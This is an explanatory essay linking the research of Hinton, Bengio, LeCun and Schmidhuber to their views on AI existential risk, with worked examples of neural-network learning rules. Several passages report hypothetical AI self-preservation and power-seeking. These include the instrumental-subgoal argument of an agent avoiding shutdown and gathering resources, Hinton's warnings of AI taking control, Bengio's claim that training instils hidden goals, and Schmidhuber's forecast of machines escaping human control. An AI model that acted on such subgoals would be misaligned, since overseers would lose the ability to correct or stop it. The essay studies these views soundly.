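# How the research programmes of Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber relate to their views on AI risk

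## The four researchers and what they say about AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists who helped to found deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called neural networks learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The leading AI systems of 2026 use methods that they, their students and their rivals developed from the 1980s onward. Hinton and Bengio think that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that governments should act on the danger now. LeCun and Schmidhuber do not share this fear.

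The four men's research may explain their disagreement, at least in part. Each spent decades on a particular idea of what intelligence is and how to build it, which may make some dangers easy for him to imagine and others seem absurd.

### Four laboratories

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, where he made his name. In 1986, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that persuaded many researchers to train neural networks by backpropagation, a method explained below. In 2012, he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition network that beat its competitors so clearly that much of the field changed direction. He sold his company, DNNresearch, to Google, where he worked until 2023. Fortune reports that he left because he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

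Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, where he founded the institute now called Mila. In 2003 his group published a network that turned each word of a text into a list of learned numbers and used these to predict the next word. In 2014 the group introduced attention, which lets a network weigh the parts of its input by their relevance to the output it is producing. Modern language models use both ideas. Bengio also directs the science at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI.

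LeCun is a professor at New York University. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s he developed the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. Banks later used his networks to read cheques. He led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013, and left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. The company builds world models, which learn to predict how the world will change, including in response to actions. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

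Schmidhuber did most of his work at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He and Sepp Hochreiter invented long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with memory cells that can hold information over long sequences, which later improved speech recognition on more than two billion Android phones. According to his biography for a machine-learning conference, ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), his main goal since the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He now holds posts at IDSIA and at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. He is almost as well known for arguing that his laboratory published many of the field's central ideas first as he is for his research. He has fought LeCun over credit for years, although the two agree about AI risk.

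### Networks, agents and the source of the worry

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes on the result. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the signals, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. The weights and constants store what the network has learned.

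Backpropagation is the standard way to find good weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the answer, and works backward with the chain rule of calculus to compute how much each weight contributed to it. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

The simplest example has two connections in a row and no nonlinear function. An input of 1 is multiplied by the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 to give 6. The right answer is 5, so the error is 1. The penalty is half the squared error. Its slope with respect to w₂ is the error times the signal that reached w₂, which is 1 × 2 = 2. Its slope with respect to w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input, which is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Subtracting a tenth of each slope gives w₁ = 1.7 and w₂ = 2.8, and the output becomes 4.76, much closer to 5. Large systems repeat this over billions of weights and enormous numbers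 of examples. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, and it is very hard to work out from the finished weights.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers can turn an LLM into an agent by placing it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, other software carries out the action, and the model receives the result and chooses again.

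Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best-known argument that AI poses such a risk is based on instrumental subgoals, which are things useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made it famous. An agent given a factory to run will run it better with more money and electricity, and it cannot run the factory at all if someone switches it off. A good enough planner could therefore plan to gather resources and avoid shutdown even if no one asked it to.

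Hinton uses this argument too. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as warning that an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want people out of the way, even with no bad actor involved. He added that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them." The argument requires no malice, but it does require a machine that plans well enough to find such steps and has no stronger rule against taking them. The four researchers disagree about these two requirements.

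### Research programmes and risk views

A research programme is the set of core assumptions, methods and long-term goals that guide a scientist's work over many years. The term comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who observed that scientists protect a hard core of assumptions and adjust less central hypotheses when results are disappointing. The term fits these four because each kept his core assumptions through long periods when most colleagues thought they were wrong.

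A view on AI risk is harder to define, since "worried" and "not worried" each cover many opinions. It helps to split such a view into five questions: how soon AI will surpass people, whether it will pursue goals of its own, whether its designers can control those goals, how bad failure would be, and what people should do about the risk.

An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters, although none of the four men derives his opinion this way. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI surpasses people this century, a 70% chance that such AI has goals of its own, a 40% chance that designers then fail to control those goals, and a 40% chance that the failure is fatal to humanity. If each figure is conditional on the ones before it, the chance of all four happening is about 10%. Lowering only the chance that designers fail, from 40% to 2%, reduces the total to about 0.5%. Two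 people can therefore agree on nearly everything about the future of AI and still look like an alarmist and a sceptic. What to do about the risk is a separate question, because the answer also depends on what a person thinks governments and companies can do.

### Positions in late 2026

Of the four, Hinton has spoken most often about AI risk. On 9 September 2026 he appeared on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, a day after Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the broadcast, says Hinton replied that 10% did not seem unreasonable, that nobody knows how to estimate the chance properly, and that a figure as low as 1% would be silly. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, and later 10 to 20, but now thought it might be ten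 years or less. Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026) described a surge in fears of extinction that week.

A month later, Hinton gave *The Guardian* a range of 10% to 20% for extinction over the coming decades. He was answering Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that the number had no scientific basis. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

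That is a sensible way to read Hinton's numbers, because they do not all measure the same thing. At the BBC he was responding to a forecast about the next ten years, while the *Guardian* range covers several decades. *Fortune* gives the same 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists, so that figure does not account for how likely superintelligence is. He consistently claims that the risk is too large to ignore.

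His policy views are less drastic than one would expect from the numbers. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises an interview of 6 October in which he said that AI development will not stop and that its uses in science, medicine and education are too valuable to refuse. He had been using GPT to test a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm, and experiments that once took a week took minutes. He wants developers to prove a frontier system safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine, and he thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists the same month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

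Hinton has since sounded more pessimistic. In a *Guardian* interview published on 3 November, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026), he said that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. He also expected that it could cause a large incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. On 20 November, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton had given Channel 4 News a similar warning.

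Bengio is also alarmed but puts more weight on a technical remedy. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, he compared training an AI to raising a charming baby tiger without knowing what sort of adult it will become. By April 2026 he was arguing that current training methods inevitably give AI systems hidden goals, and that developers should build systems that model what is true without pursuing goals in the world. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to such a solution.

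Bengio is optimistic about what is possible but still worried about what companies are doing. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That month he and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI, and in October 2026 he signed another open letter.

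LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence makes a system want to take control, which he called a fallacy in a February 2024 interview with *Time*. In his view, an AI will have the goals and guardrails its designers give it. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S.", and said in a lecture that month that the kind of AI he hopes to build was years away, if not a decade. He has long compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which engineers achieved by building engines and improving them. He opposes regulating AI research, as distinct from products.

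Schmidhuber's position is the most unusual of the four, and he has stated it less often than the others. His fullest treatment of risk is in *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (Scarfe, 2025), a podcast released in January 2025 but filmed earlier. He expects AIs to go from being tools to having their own goals, but he dismisses the fear of conflict. He argues that superintelligent AI scientists will want to protect life because they will be fascinated by their own origins, and that they will care more about one another and about expanding into space than about affairs on Earth. In the meantime, he argues, commercial pressure favours friendly AI.

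More recently he has talked about what AI still lacks. In a two-part podcast interview from June 2026, *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (The Information Bottleneck, 2026), he described LLMs as very good predictors that imitate the web, and said that acting in the world takes a controller that plans with a world model. In the second part he said that there can be no human-level general AI until a robot can use human tools, and that today's systems can't deal with a leaking pipe. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, a technical note from September, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that full self-improvement will need self-improving hardware as well as software.

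Calling Schmidhuber a sceptic about existential risk is therefore a little misleading. In a November 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the present moment to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago. He said that AIs will spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that "humans won't be able to follow." A permanent loss of human control over the future counts as existential under the definition above, and Schmidhuber forecasts something close to it. He differs from Hinton mainly in expecting the machines to leave people in peace, and in not minding that the future belongs to the machines.

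| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon? | Perhaps ten years or less | Five to twenty years (his 2023 estimate) | Years, if not a decade (2024) | No date; robots must first master human tools |
| Goals of its own? | Yes, by way of subgoals | Yes, with current training methods | No, only goals that designers build in | Yes, eventually |
| Controllable? | Nobody yet knows how | Not as built now; perhaps with a different design | Yes, through built-in objectives and guardrails | Not in the long run |
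| How bad is failure? | Extinction, at 10% to 20% | Extinction; even 1% is too much | Faults that engineers can correct | Little conflict; AIs protect life and turn to space |
| What to do? | Proof of safety before release; a global body | Build AI without goals; no superintelligence until it is safe | Keep research free; regulate products | Keep building; the market favours friendly AI |
| Latest statement | 20 November 2026 (Kennedy) | October 2026, open letter; on a remedy, January 2026 (Fortune) | 12 October 2026, Seoul; answers above from 2024 and earlier | September 2026 (Schmidhuber); on risk itself, January 2025 (Scarfe) |

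The four researchers divide differently depending on the question. On whether AI will have goals of its own, Schmidhuber agrees with Hinton and Bengio, while LeCun disagrees with all three. On control, Bengio and LeCun both think a better design could work, but of the two, only Bengio thinks the present design is leading to disaster.

### A forecast that could fail

It is easy to find a connection between a researcher's work and his opinions when you already know both, so we need to state the hypothesis in a way that could turn out false. The test is whether a forecaster in 2022 who had read everything the four men had published as scientists, but knew nothing about their employers, politics, families or public remarks, could have predicted each man's answer to each of the five questions.

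Hinton and Bengio both went public with their alarm about AI in 2023. The date of their research matters because a worried scientist may change what he works on. Bengio launched LawZero because he was worried, so his work there cannot have caused that worry.

Correctly predicting which two of the four researchers are alarmed would prove little, since a random guess would be right one time in six. Predicting their twenty answers to the five questions is a harder test, but not as hard as it sounds, because the answers are related. For example, someone who thinks that AI will have only the goals people give it is unlikely to worry much about losing control of it.

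The test can give a mixed result, as it does for Schmidhuber. A forecaster who knew that he had worked on self-improving machines since 1987 would probably guess that he expects them to surpass their makers. It would be much harder to guess from the algorithms whether he dreads that or looks forward to it. The hypothesis would also be weaker if two people with nearly the same research programme gave opposite answers, or if one person's answers changed while his programme stayed the same.

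## Hinton: learning in brains compared with learning in digital computers

Hinton has spent most of his career trying to find out how the brain learns. He built networks of simple artificial neurons and looked for rules that would let them learn, hoping that a rule that worked well in a network might also be one the brain uses. In *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, a *Scientific American* article, Hinton (1992) presented such networks as a way to test theories of how the brain trains itself.

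As a student at Cambridge, Hinton used to visit the philosopher Bernard Williams, who pointed out that different thoughts must be different physical arrangements of the brain. In a computer, by contrast, the software is independent of the hardware. More than fifty years later, Hinton's case that machines will overtake people depended on this difference. Joshua Rothman describes the visits in a November 2023 *New Yorker* profile, which Scanlan reprints with notes.

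### A learning rule that a brain could use

In 1983 Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski discovered the learning rule Hinton liked best, for a network they named the Boltzmann machine after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. The classic account is Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985).

Each unit in a Boltzmann machine is either on (1) or off (0), and each connection has the same weight in both directions. Some units are visible, so the experimenter can set them to represent an image or other data. The rest are hidden. At each update, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the total. A large positive total makes the unit almost certain to turn on, and a total of zero gives it a 50% chance.

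If the units keep updating, the network approaches what physicists call thermal equilibrium. Individual units still switch on and off, but the probability of each overall pattern stops changing. That probability depends only on the pattern's energy, a number that falls when positive weights connect units that are both on. Patterns with lower energy occur more often.

The hidden units are meant to represent whatever caused the data. In his Nobel lecture, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton gave the example of a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. The visible units stand for lines on the page, and the hidden units stand for possible edges in three dimensions. With the right weights, the network settles on one of the two interpretations.

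To find those weights, the experimenter holds the visible units to real data, lets the hidden units settle, and measures how often each connected pair is on at the same time. Then the experimenter releases the visible units, lets the whole network run freely, and measures again. The weight between units i and j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

where the s's are the states of the two units, the angle brackets mean an average, and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If two units are on together 70% of the time with real data and 50% of the time in free running, and ε is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.02. Patterns that go with real data become more probable, and patterns that the network produces only when left to itself become less so. Learning stops when the two averages match.

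The best change to one weight depends on all the other weights, so it is surprising that such a simple rule works. Hinton (2007) explains in *Boltzmann Machines* that the difference between the two averages contains all the information about the rest of the network needed to adjust a connection's weight.

That is the main reason he thought the rule was more brain-like than backpropagation. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, could plausibly register how often the neurons on either side of it are active together. Backpropagation's backward pass instead carries a measure of how sensitive the error is to each unit, and nobody knew of anything like that in the brain. Backpropagation in its usual form also needs someone to supply the right answers, whereas a Boltzmann machine needs only data.

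In his Nobel lecture, Hinton recalled that he and Sejnowski were completely convinced they had found out how the brain works, and expected a Nobel Prize in medicine for it. He kept looking for learning rules that the brain might use. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) count it as a merit of their method that each adjustment to a synapse depends only on the two neurons it joins.

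Boltzmann machines learned slowly because a big network takes a long time to reach equilibrium, and the difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either one. Seventeen years after the original discovery, Hinton realised that removing the connections between hidden units made learning much faster. From 2006 to 2011, his laboratory, Bengio's and LeCun's used stacks of these restricted Boltzmann machines to give deep networks good starting weights, then finished the training with backpropagation. Google began using a speech recogniser of this type in 2012. But once researchers knew that deep networks could work, they found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines.

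Hinton told Rothman that backpropagation was intellectually unsatisfying but "it just works better." LeCun, by contrast, thought backpropagation was clean and the Boltzmann machine was ugly because of its randomness. Hinton still expects the brain's learning method, when someone finds it, to involve unlearning during sleep, which is how he thinks of the Boltzmann machine's free-running phase.

### The family-tree network

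Hinton's belief that LLMs understand language goes back to a network so small that he could inspect what each unit had learned. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew up two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Together they contain 104 facts of the form "Victoria, husband, James". He used backpropagation to train the network to give the third item from the first two.

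Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that any two people were alike. But the network had to represent the 24 people in a layer of only six units, and could do this well only by finding features that many people shared. One of the six units came to separate the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family, though Hinton had labelled neither in the training data.

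He trained it on 100 of the facts and kept back four as a test. It got all four right in one run and three in a second run with different starting weights. Eight answers are a small sample, but the people in the test questions had never appeared with the correct answers in training. Simple correlations would therefore have favoured wrong answers, so the network had to use the features to answer correctly.

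Hinton now calls this a tiny language model, with the first two items as the words so far and the third as the next word. In the abstract for his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he describes today's LLMs as its descendants. The network combined the theory that a word's meaning is a set of features with the theory that it is the word's relations to other words. It learned features from the relations and used them to predict words. It stored no sentences, yet it could complete ones it had never seen. Hinton thinks that people understand sentences in much the same way, so he says that LLMs understand them too. He replies to those who call an LLM glorified autocomplete that really good autocomplete requires understanding what someone has said.

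The experiment is good evidence that learning to predict can produce sensible features that nobody put in. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the network was trained on only 24 names and 12 relationships. Critics object that people learn from experience of the world while LLMs learn from text about it, and an experiment with family facts can't show whether that difference matters. In 1986 Hinton himself suggested describing a unit simply by the set of people that switch it on, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understood what "old" means.

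Hinton's answer to those questions matters for his view of risk. If LLMs only recited text, a thousand copies of one would amount to a large store of text, and people would have little reason to fear that they might outwit us.

### Mortal and immortal computers

During his last few years at Google, Hinton was trying to make computers more like brains. A digital computer stores each weight as a number. He wanted analog chips that would store each weight as the conductance at a particular point on the chip, which he hoped would cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts. The drawback of this approach, which Hinton called mortal computing, was that nobody could copy the weights from one chip to another, so every machine would have to learn for itself and its knowledge would be lost when it broke.

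At the time, Hinton still assumed that brains were better than digital models. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long held this view and gave his change of mind as one reason for leaving Google in May 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as having "suddenly switched" his opinion on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He told The New Yorker that he had come late to worrying about the risks.

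Chatbots had a lot to do with it. Hinton once answered an interview request from Fox News by saying that Fox News is an "oxy moron", and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It missed the pun at first. When he pointed out the space before "moron", he was astonished that it explained the joke as meaning Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

He gave his argument in full in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023. The abstract, on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page, comes down to this:

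1. An analog computer such as a brain learns to use the quirks of its own hardware, so its knowledge dies with the hardware. It can pass knowledge on only by teaching, which is slow and painful.
2. A digital model runs in exactly the same way on different machines, so there can be many copies of it.
3. The copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
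4. Digital computers can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.
5. Therefore large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

Teaching is slow because it conveys only the teacher's answers, not the connections that produce them. Hinton helped develop distillation, an efficient way for one neural network to teach another. The student network learns to imitate the probabilities that the teacher network gives to every possible answer. Hinton compares this to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but looks a lot like a Raphael. The student learns more from this than from the word "Titian" alone, but still far less than the teacher knows.

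Averaging avoids the problem. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.01. The average change is +0.015, so both copies move to 0.515, and they do the same with every other weight. Each copy now carries some of the effect of data it never processed. This is an ordinary way to train large models. It requires copies of the same network that keep the same weights, so two people could not do it even if they could read out their own synapses, because their brains are wired differently.

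Copies of a digital model can share far more information per second than people can by speaking. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to share. At 39 bits per second, the figure Bengio cites for human speech, saying all the weights aloud would take 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton giving a lower estimate, that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits, which would take about 800 years to say at the same rate.

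Engineers routinely do the copying and averaging, so that part of the argument is hard to dispute. The claim about backpropagation summarises what researchers have tried so far, and few had tried harder than Hinton to find an alternative. The conclusion also assumes that a system that learns enough will be intelligent. The abstract doesn't state this assumption, but Hinton takes it for granted in his research programme. Someone who thinks LLMs lack an essential ingredient of intelligence could accept all the facts about copying and still expect machines to stay behind people for a long time.

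The premises are also old. Computers could copy numbers perfectly in 1986, and Hinton had known for decades that backpropagation worked better than the rule he preferred. The chatbots' strong performance was new. A forecaster in 2022 could have assembled the argument from Hinton's published work, but would have had to guess that he would soon believe it. The argument doesn't include a date, and Hinton has misjudged timing before, as when he expected AI to overtake radiologists within about five years.

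### Huszár's objections

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, criticised the argument that same month. One of his objections was that a model learns very little from each example. If so, the 13,000 years measure how much data the copies can exchange, and that data may contain little new knowledge.

Research from 2025 supports him. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued that when a model learns by trial and error, with one score per attempt, each attempt provides only about one bit of information. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each make a thousand attempts, and every attempt is simply right or wrong. The results contain at most a million bits, about as much information as a person conveys in seven hours of reading aloud. To share these results, the copies might still send each other trillions of bits.

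Models learn more than this when they predict text, because every word gives feedback on a prediction. But in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can hold at most about 3.6 bits per weight. On that estimate, it would take around 2,900 years to speak all the information that a trillion weights can hold.

So the calculation exaggerates the digital advantage, in some cases greatly, but the advantage may still be large. Learning little from each example is a serious handicap where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of machine. Where examples are plentiful, thousands of copies can make up for it by processing more of them. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, needs far more reading than a biologist to learn biology, but it has read more than any biologist could. Hinton was comparing total knowledge,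 and in the Bristol abstract he says that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. They can also apply this knowledge. Ma mentions Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system with properties like those of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

Huszár's other objection was that the failure to find a good learning method for analog hardware proves little. This seems right, since the brain is an analog learner and works very well, so a good method must exist even though researchers have not found it. It may even resemble backpropagation. Scientists are now taking that idea more seriously, according to The Indian Panorama's *AI scientists are producing new theories of how the brain learns*, although backpropagation long seemed too unwieldy for evolution to have found.

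If the brain's method is as good as backpropagation, or better, then Hinton's fourth premise gives no reason to rank machines above people. That would only partly weaken his conclusion, because a better analog rule would help engineers build better analog machines but would not let one person copy another's memory. The progress of digital systems in 2025 and 2026 shows that backpropagation can achieve a lot, but it does not show what the best analog method could do. In a Queen's University lecture dated January 2026, Hinton still held that digital computation is inherently superior, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Living with Alien Beings* (2026).

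### From intelligence to danger

The Cambridge abstract ends with machines that are much more intelligent than people, but it does not claim that they would do any harm. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract from that November, Hinton repeats most of the argument and adds that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people could probably not stop it, so the most urgent problem is to ensure that it never wants to. He also draws a more reassuring comparison with biology, suggesting that digital minds should be less susceptible to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve.

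Hinton uses Omohundro's argument about instrumental subgoals to explain why a machine might seek control. Brown reports that in May 2023 Hinton worried that someone would give AIs the ability to create their own subgoals. The argument does not depend on digital hardware. A mortal computer that planned well enough would have the same reason to gather resources, and perhaps a stronger reason to avoid destruction, since it would have no backup.

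Hinton gave another argument for the same danger in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024. As Gardels describes it, he argued that superintelligences would compete for resources and that the most aggressive would win. This competition would bring back the evolutionary pressure whose absence had reassured him three months earlier. The argument does not depend on any view of how brains learn.

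If AI understands people, as Hinton believes, one kind of accident is less likely. Ma describes his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted the reduction for their own benefit. Hinton still fears an AI that knows what people want but takes control anyway, because that is the way to get things done. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he says that we may be able to keep such systems benevolent, but also that we may not.

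Digital hardware does affect whether people could undo a mistake. A model can survive the destruction of every computer it runs on, as long as someone has stored the weights. Whether it would use that advantage against people depends on its goals. Hinton's best-known research is of little help in predicting those goals, because a Boltzmann machine fits data and the family-tree network completes facts, and neither chooses actions in the world. When he later proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts towards people, he drew on the psychology of parents and children.

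## Bengio: learned representations, deliberate reasoning and AI without goals

Hinton reached his view of the danger by comparing brains with digital computers. Bengio has spent much of his career comparing neural networks with deliberate human reasoning and trying to add what the networks lack. His view of what was missing shaped his estimate of how far off human-level AI was. He later used much of the same research in a design for AI that he thinks would be safe.

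In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes his working hypothesis that a few simple principles might explain intelligence, as in physics. These principles would describe how to learn, and a mind's complexity would come from what it had learned.

### Words as lists of numbers

A computer can't learn a language by counting sentences, because there are too many possible ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, so almost any long sentence is new. Bengio, Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin started from this problem in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their network gave each word its own list of learned numbers.

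Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers. A network that has learned from a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom will also give a reasonable probability to one about a dog running in a room, because the lists for "cat" and "dog" are similar, as are those for "bedroom" and "room".

Researchers call such representations distributed, because many numbers together describe each word and each number helps to describe many words. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish 2²⁰ things, which is more than a million. A network can learn each feature from whichever examples show it, so it doesn't need to see all million things. Hinton's family-tree network had learned such representations for 24 people, and Bengio's group did the same for many thousands of words of ordinary English.

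### Attention

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio were working on machine translation. The neural translation systems of the time encoded a whole sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers, then generated the translation from that list, which made translations of long sentences worse.

Their solution was to keep a separate list for every word of the original. Before writing each word of the translation, the network gives every original word a score for relevance, s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

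aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

It then takes the weighted average of the lists. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first word contributes most but the others still have some effect. Three years later, researchers at Google built the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout, and today's LLMs are based on it.

Bengio saw attention as more than a way to improve translation, since people who are thinking hard also select a few things at a time from everything they know. In his 2023 essay, he says his research on deliberate reasoning began with this work on attention.

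### The missing system 2

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms system 1, for fast intuition such as recognising a friend's face, and system 2, for slow, deliberate reasoning such as multiplying 17 by 24. Bengio thought that deep learning had become good at system 1 tasks but was still poor at system 2 tasks.

In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio proposed a network with two levels. A large unconscious state holds everything the network currently represents. Attention selects a few elements of it to form a small conscious state, which the network can use to plan, predict or produce a sentence. A prior is an assumption that a learner makes before it has any data. Bengio's prior was that much of what matters about the world fits into statements with very few variables. For example, the statement "If you let go of the glass, it will fall" is almost always true, even though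 it leaves out nearly everything in the room.

Anirudh Goyal and Bengio collected more such assumptions in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). They suggested that a network should store knowledge in separate, reusable pieces that describe causes and effects. When something in the world changes, usually only a few pieces need to change. A driver who arrives in a country where people drive on the left has to revise only one rule. A network that has stored that rule mixed with its other knowledge may have to relearn a great deal. Goyal and Bengio thought this mixing was why neural networks performed badly in unfamiliar situations.

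### Sampling instead of maximising

Careful reasoning also means keeping several explanations in mind. Bengio's group found a way to do this in 2021 with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an answer in steps and learns to produce each possible answer with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(x) = R(x) / (sum of all rewards)

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 6, 3 and 1. A GFlowNet produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas a system that maximises reward produces A every time.

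The name comes from a comparison with water in pipes. Ten litres enter, and at the first junction six go to A and four go towards B and C. At the next junction, three go to B and one to C. If the network picks each branch in proportion to its flow, it reaches B with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. With only three answers, the flows can be found by adding up the rewards. A network that designs molecules has far too many possible answers to list, so it has to learn the flows by adjusting them until the amount entering each half-built answer matches the amount leaving it.

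The group first used GFlowNets to propose molecules that might become drugs. A computer's score only roughly predicts how a molecule will behave in a laboratory, so a chemist would rather have a varied set of good candidates than many copies of the top one.

A GFlowNet can sample hypotheses in the same way. If the reward is a hypothesis's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the observed data, the GFlowNet samples from the Bayesian posterior, which means it picks each hypothesis with the probability that hypothesis has given the data. In 2022, Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues used this method to sample diagrams showing which variables depend on which.

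Sampling does not make a system safe, because the GFlowNet would still choose A six times in ten if A were a dangerous plan with a high reward. Safety depends on whether the reward measures success in the world or only how well an idea explains the evidence. Bengio's later proposal for safe AI relies on this difference.

### How ChatGPT shortened the distance

Before 2023, Bengio thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away. Because it seemed so remote, he also expected it to be quite unlike existing systems, so work on its safety seemed premature to him.

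When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found incoherent answers that suggested it was still far from system 2. But within a month or two, he was impressed by its command of language, and it could usually at least appear to reason. The following March, GPT-4 was visibly better at system 2 tasks, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent over two years working on a new training method that might provide the system 2 abilities that were still missing. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

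Bengio's two reasons partly conflict. If more computing power was closing the gap, then the ingredients he had called for in 2017 and 2020 were less necessary than he had thought, and so was his new method. But either more computing power or the new method would bring human-level AI closer. Someone who had read his papers in 2022 could have predicted that he would shorten his timeline if a network began to reason, but could not have known that this would happen within months.

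Bengio later used planning as a measure too. His slides for an October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, use data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of task AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes people, doubled every seven months. Bengio extrapolated the curve to reach human-level planning within five years. By November 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

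A short timeline alone does not justify fear, and Bengio took much of the rest of his argument from other people. He learned from Hinton's Cambridge lecture the argument that a digital system with human-level principles of intelligence would soon surpass people. He saw from AutoGPT, a program that set a chatbot to work on goals, how easily anyone could turn a language model into an agent. He then read more AI safety research and concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable.

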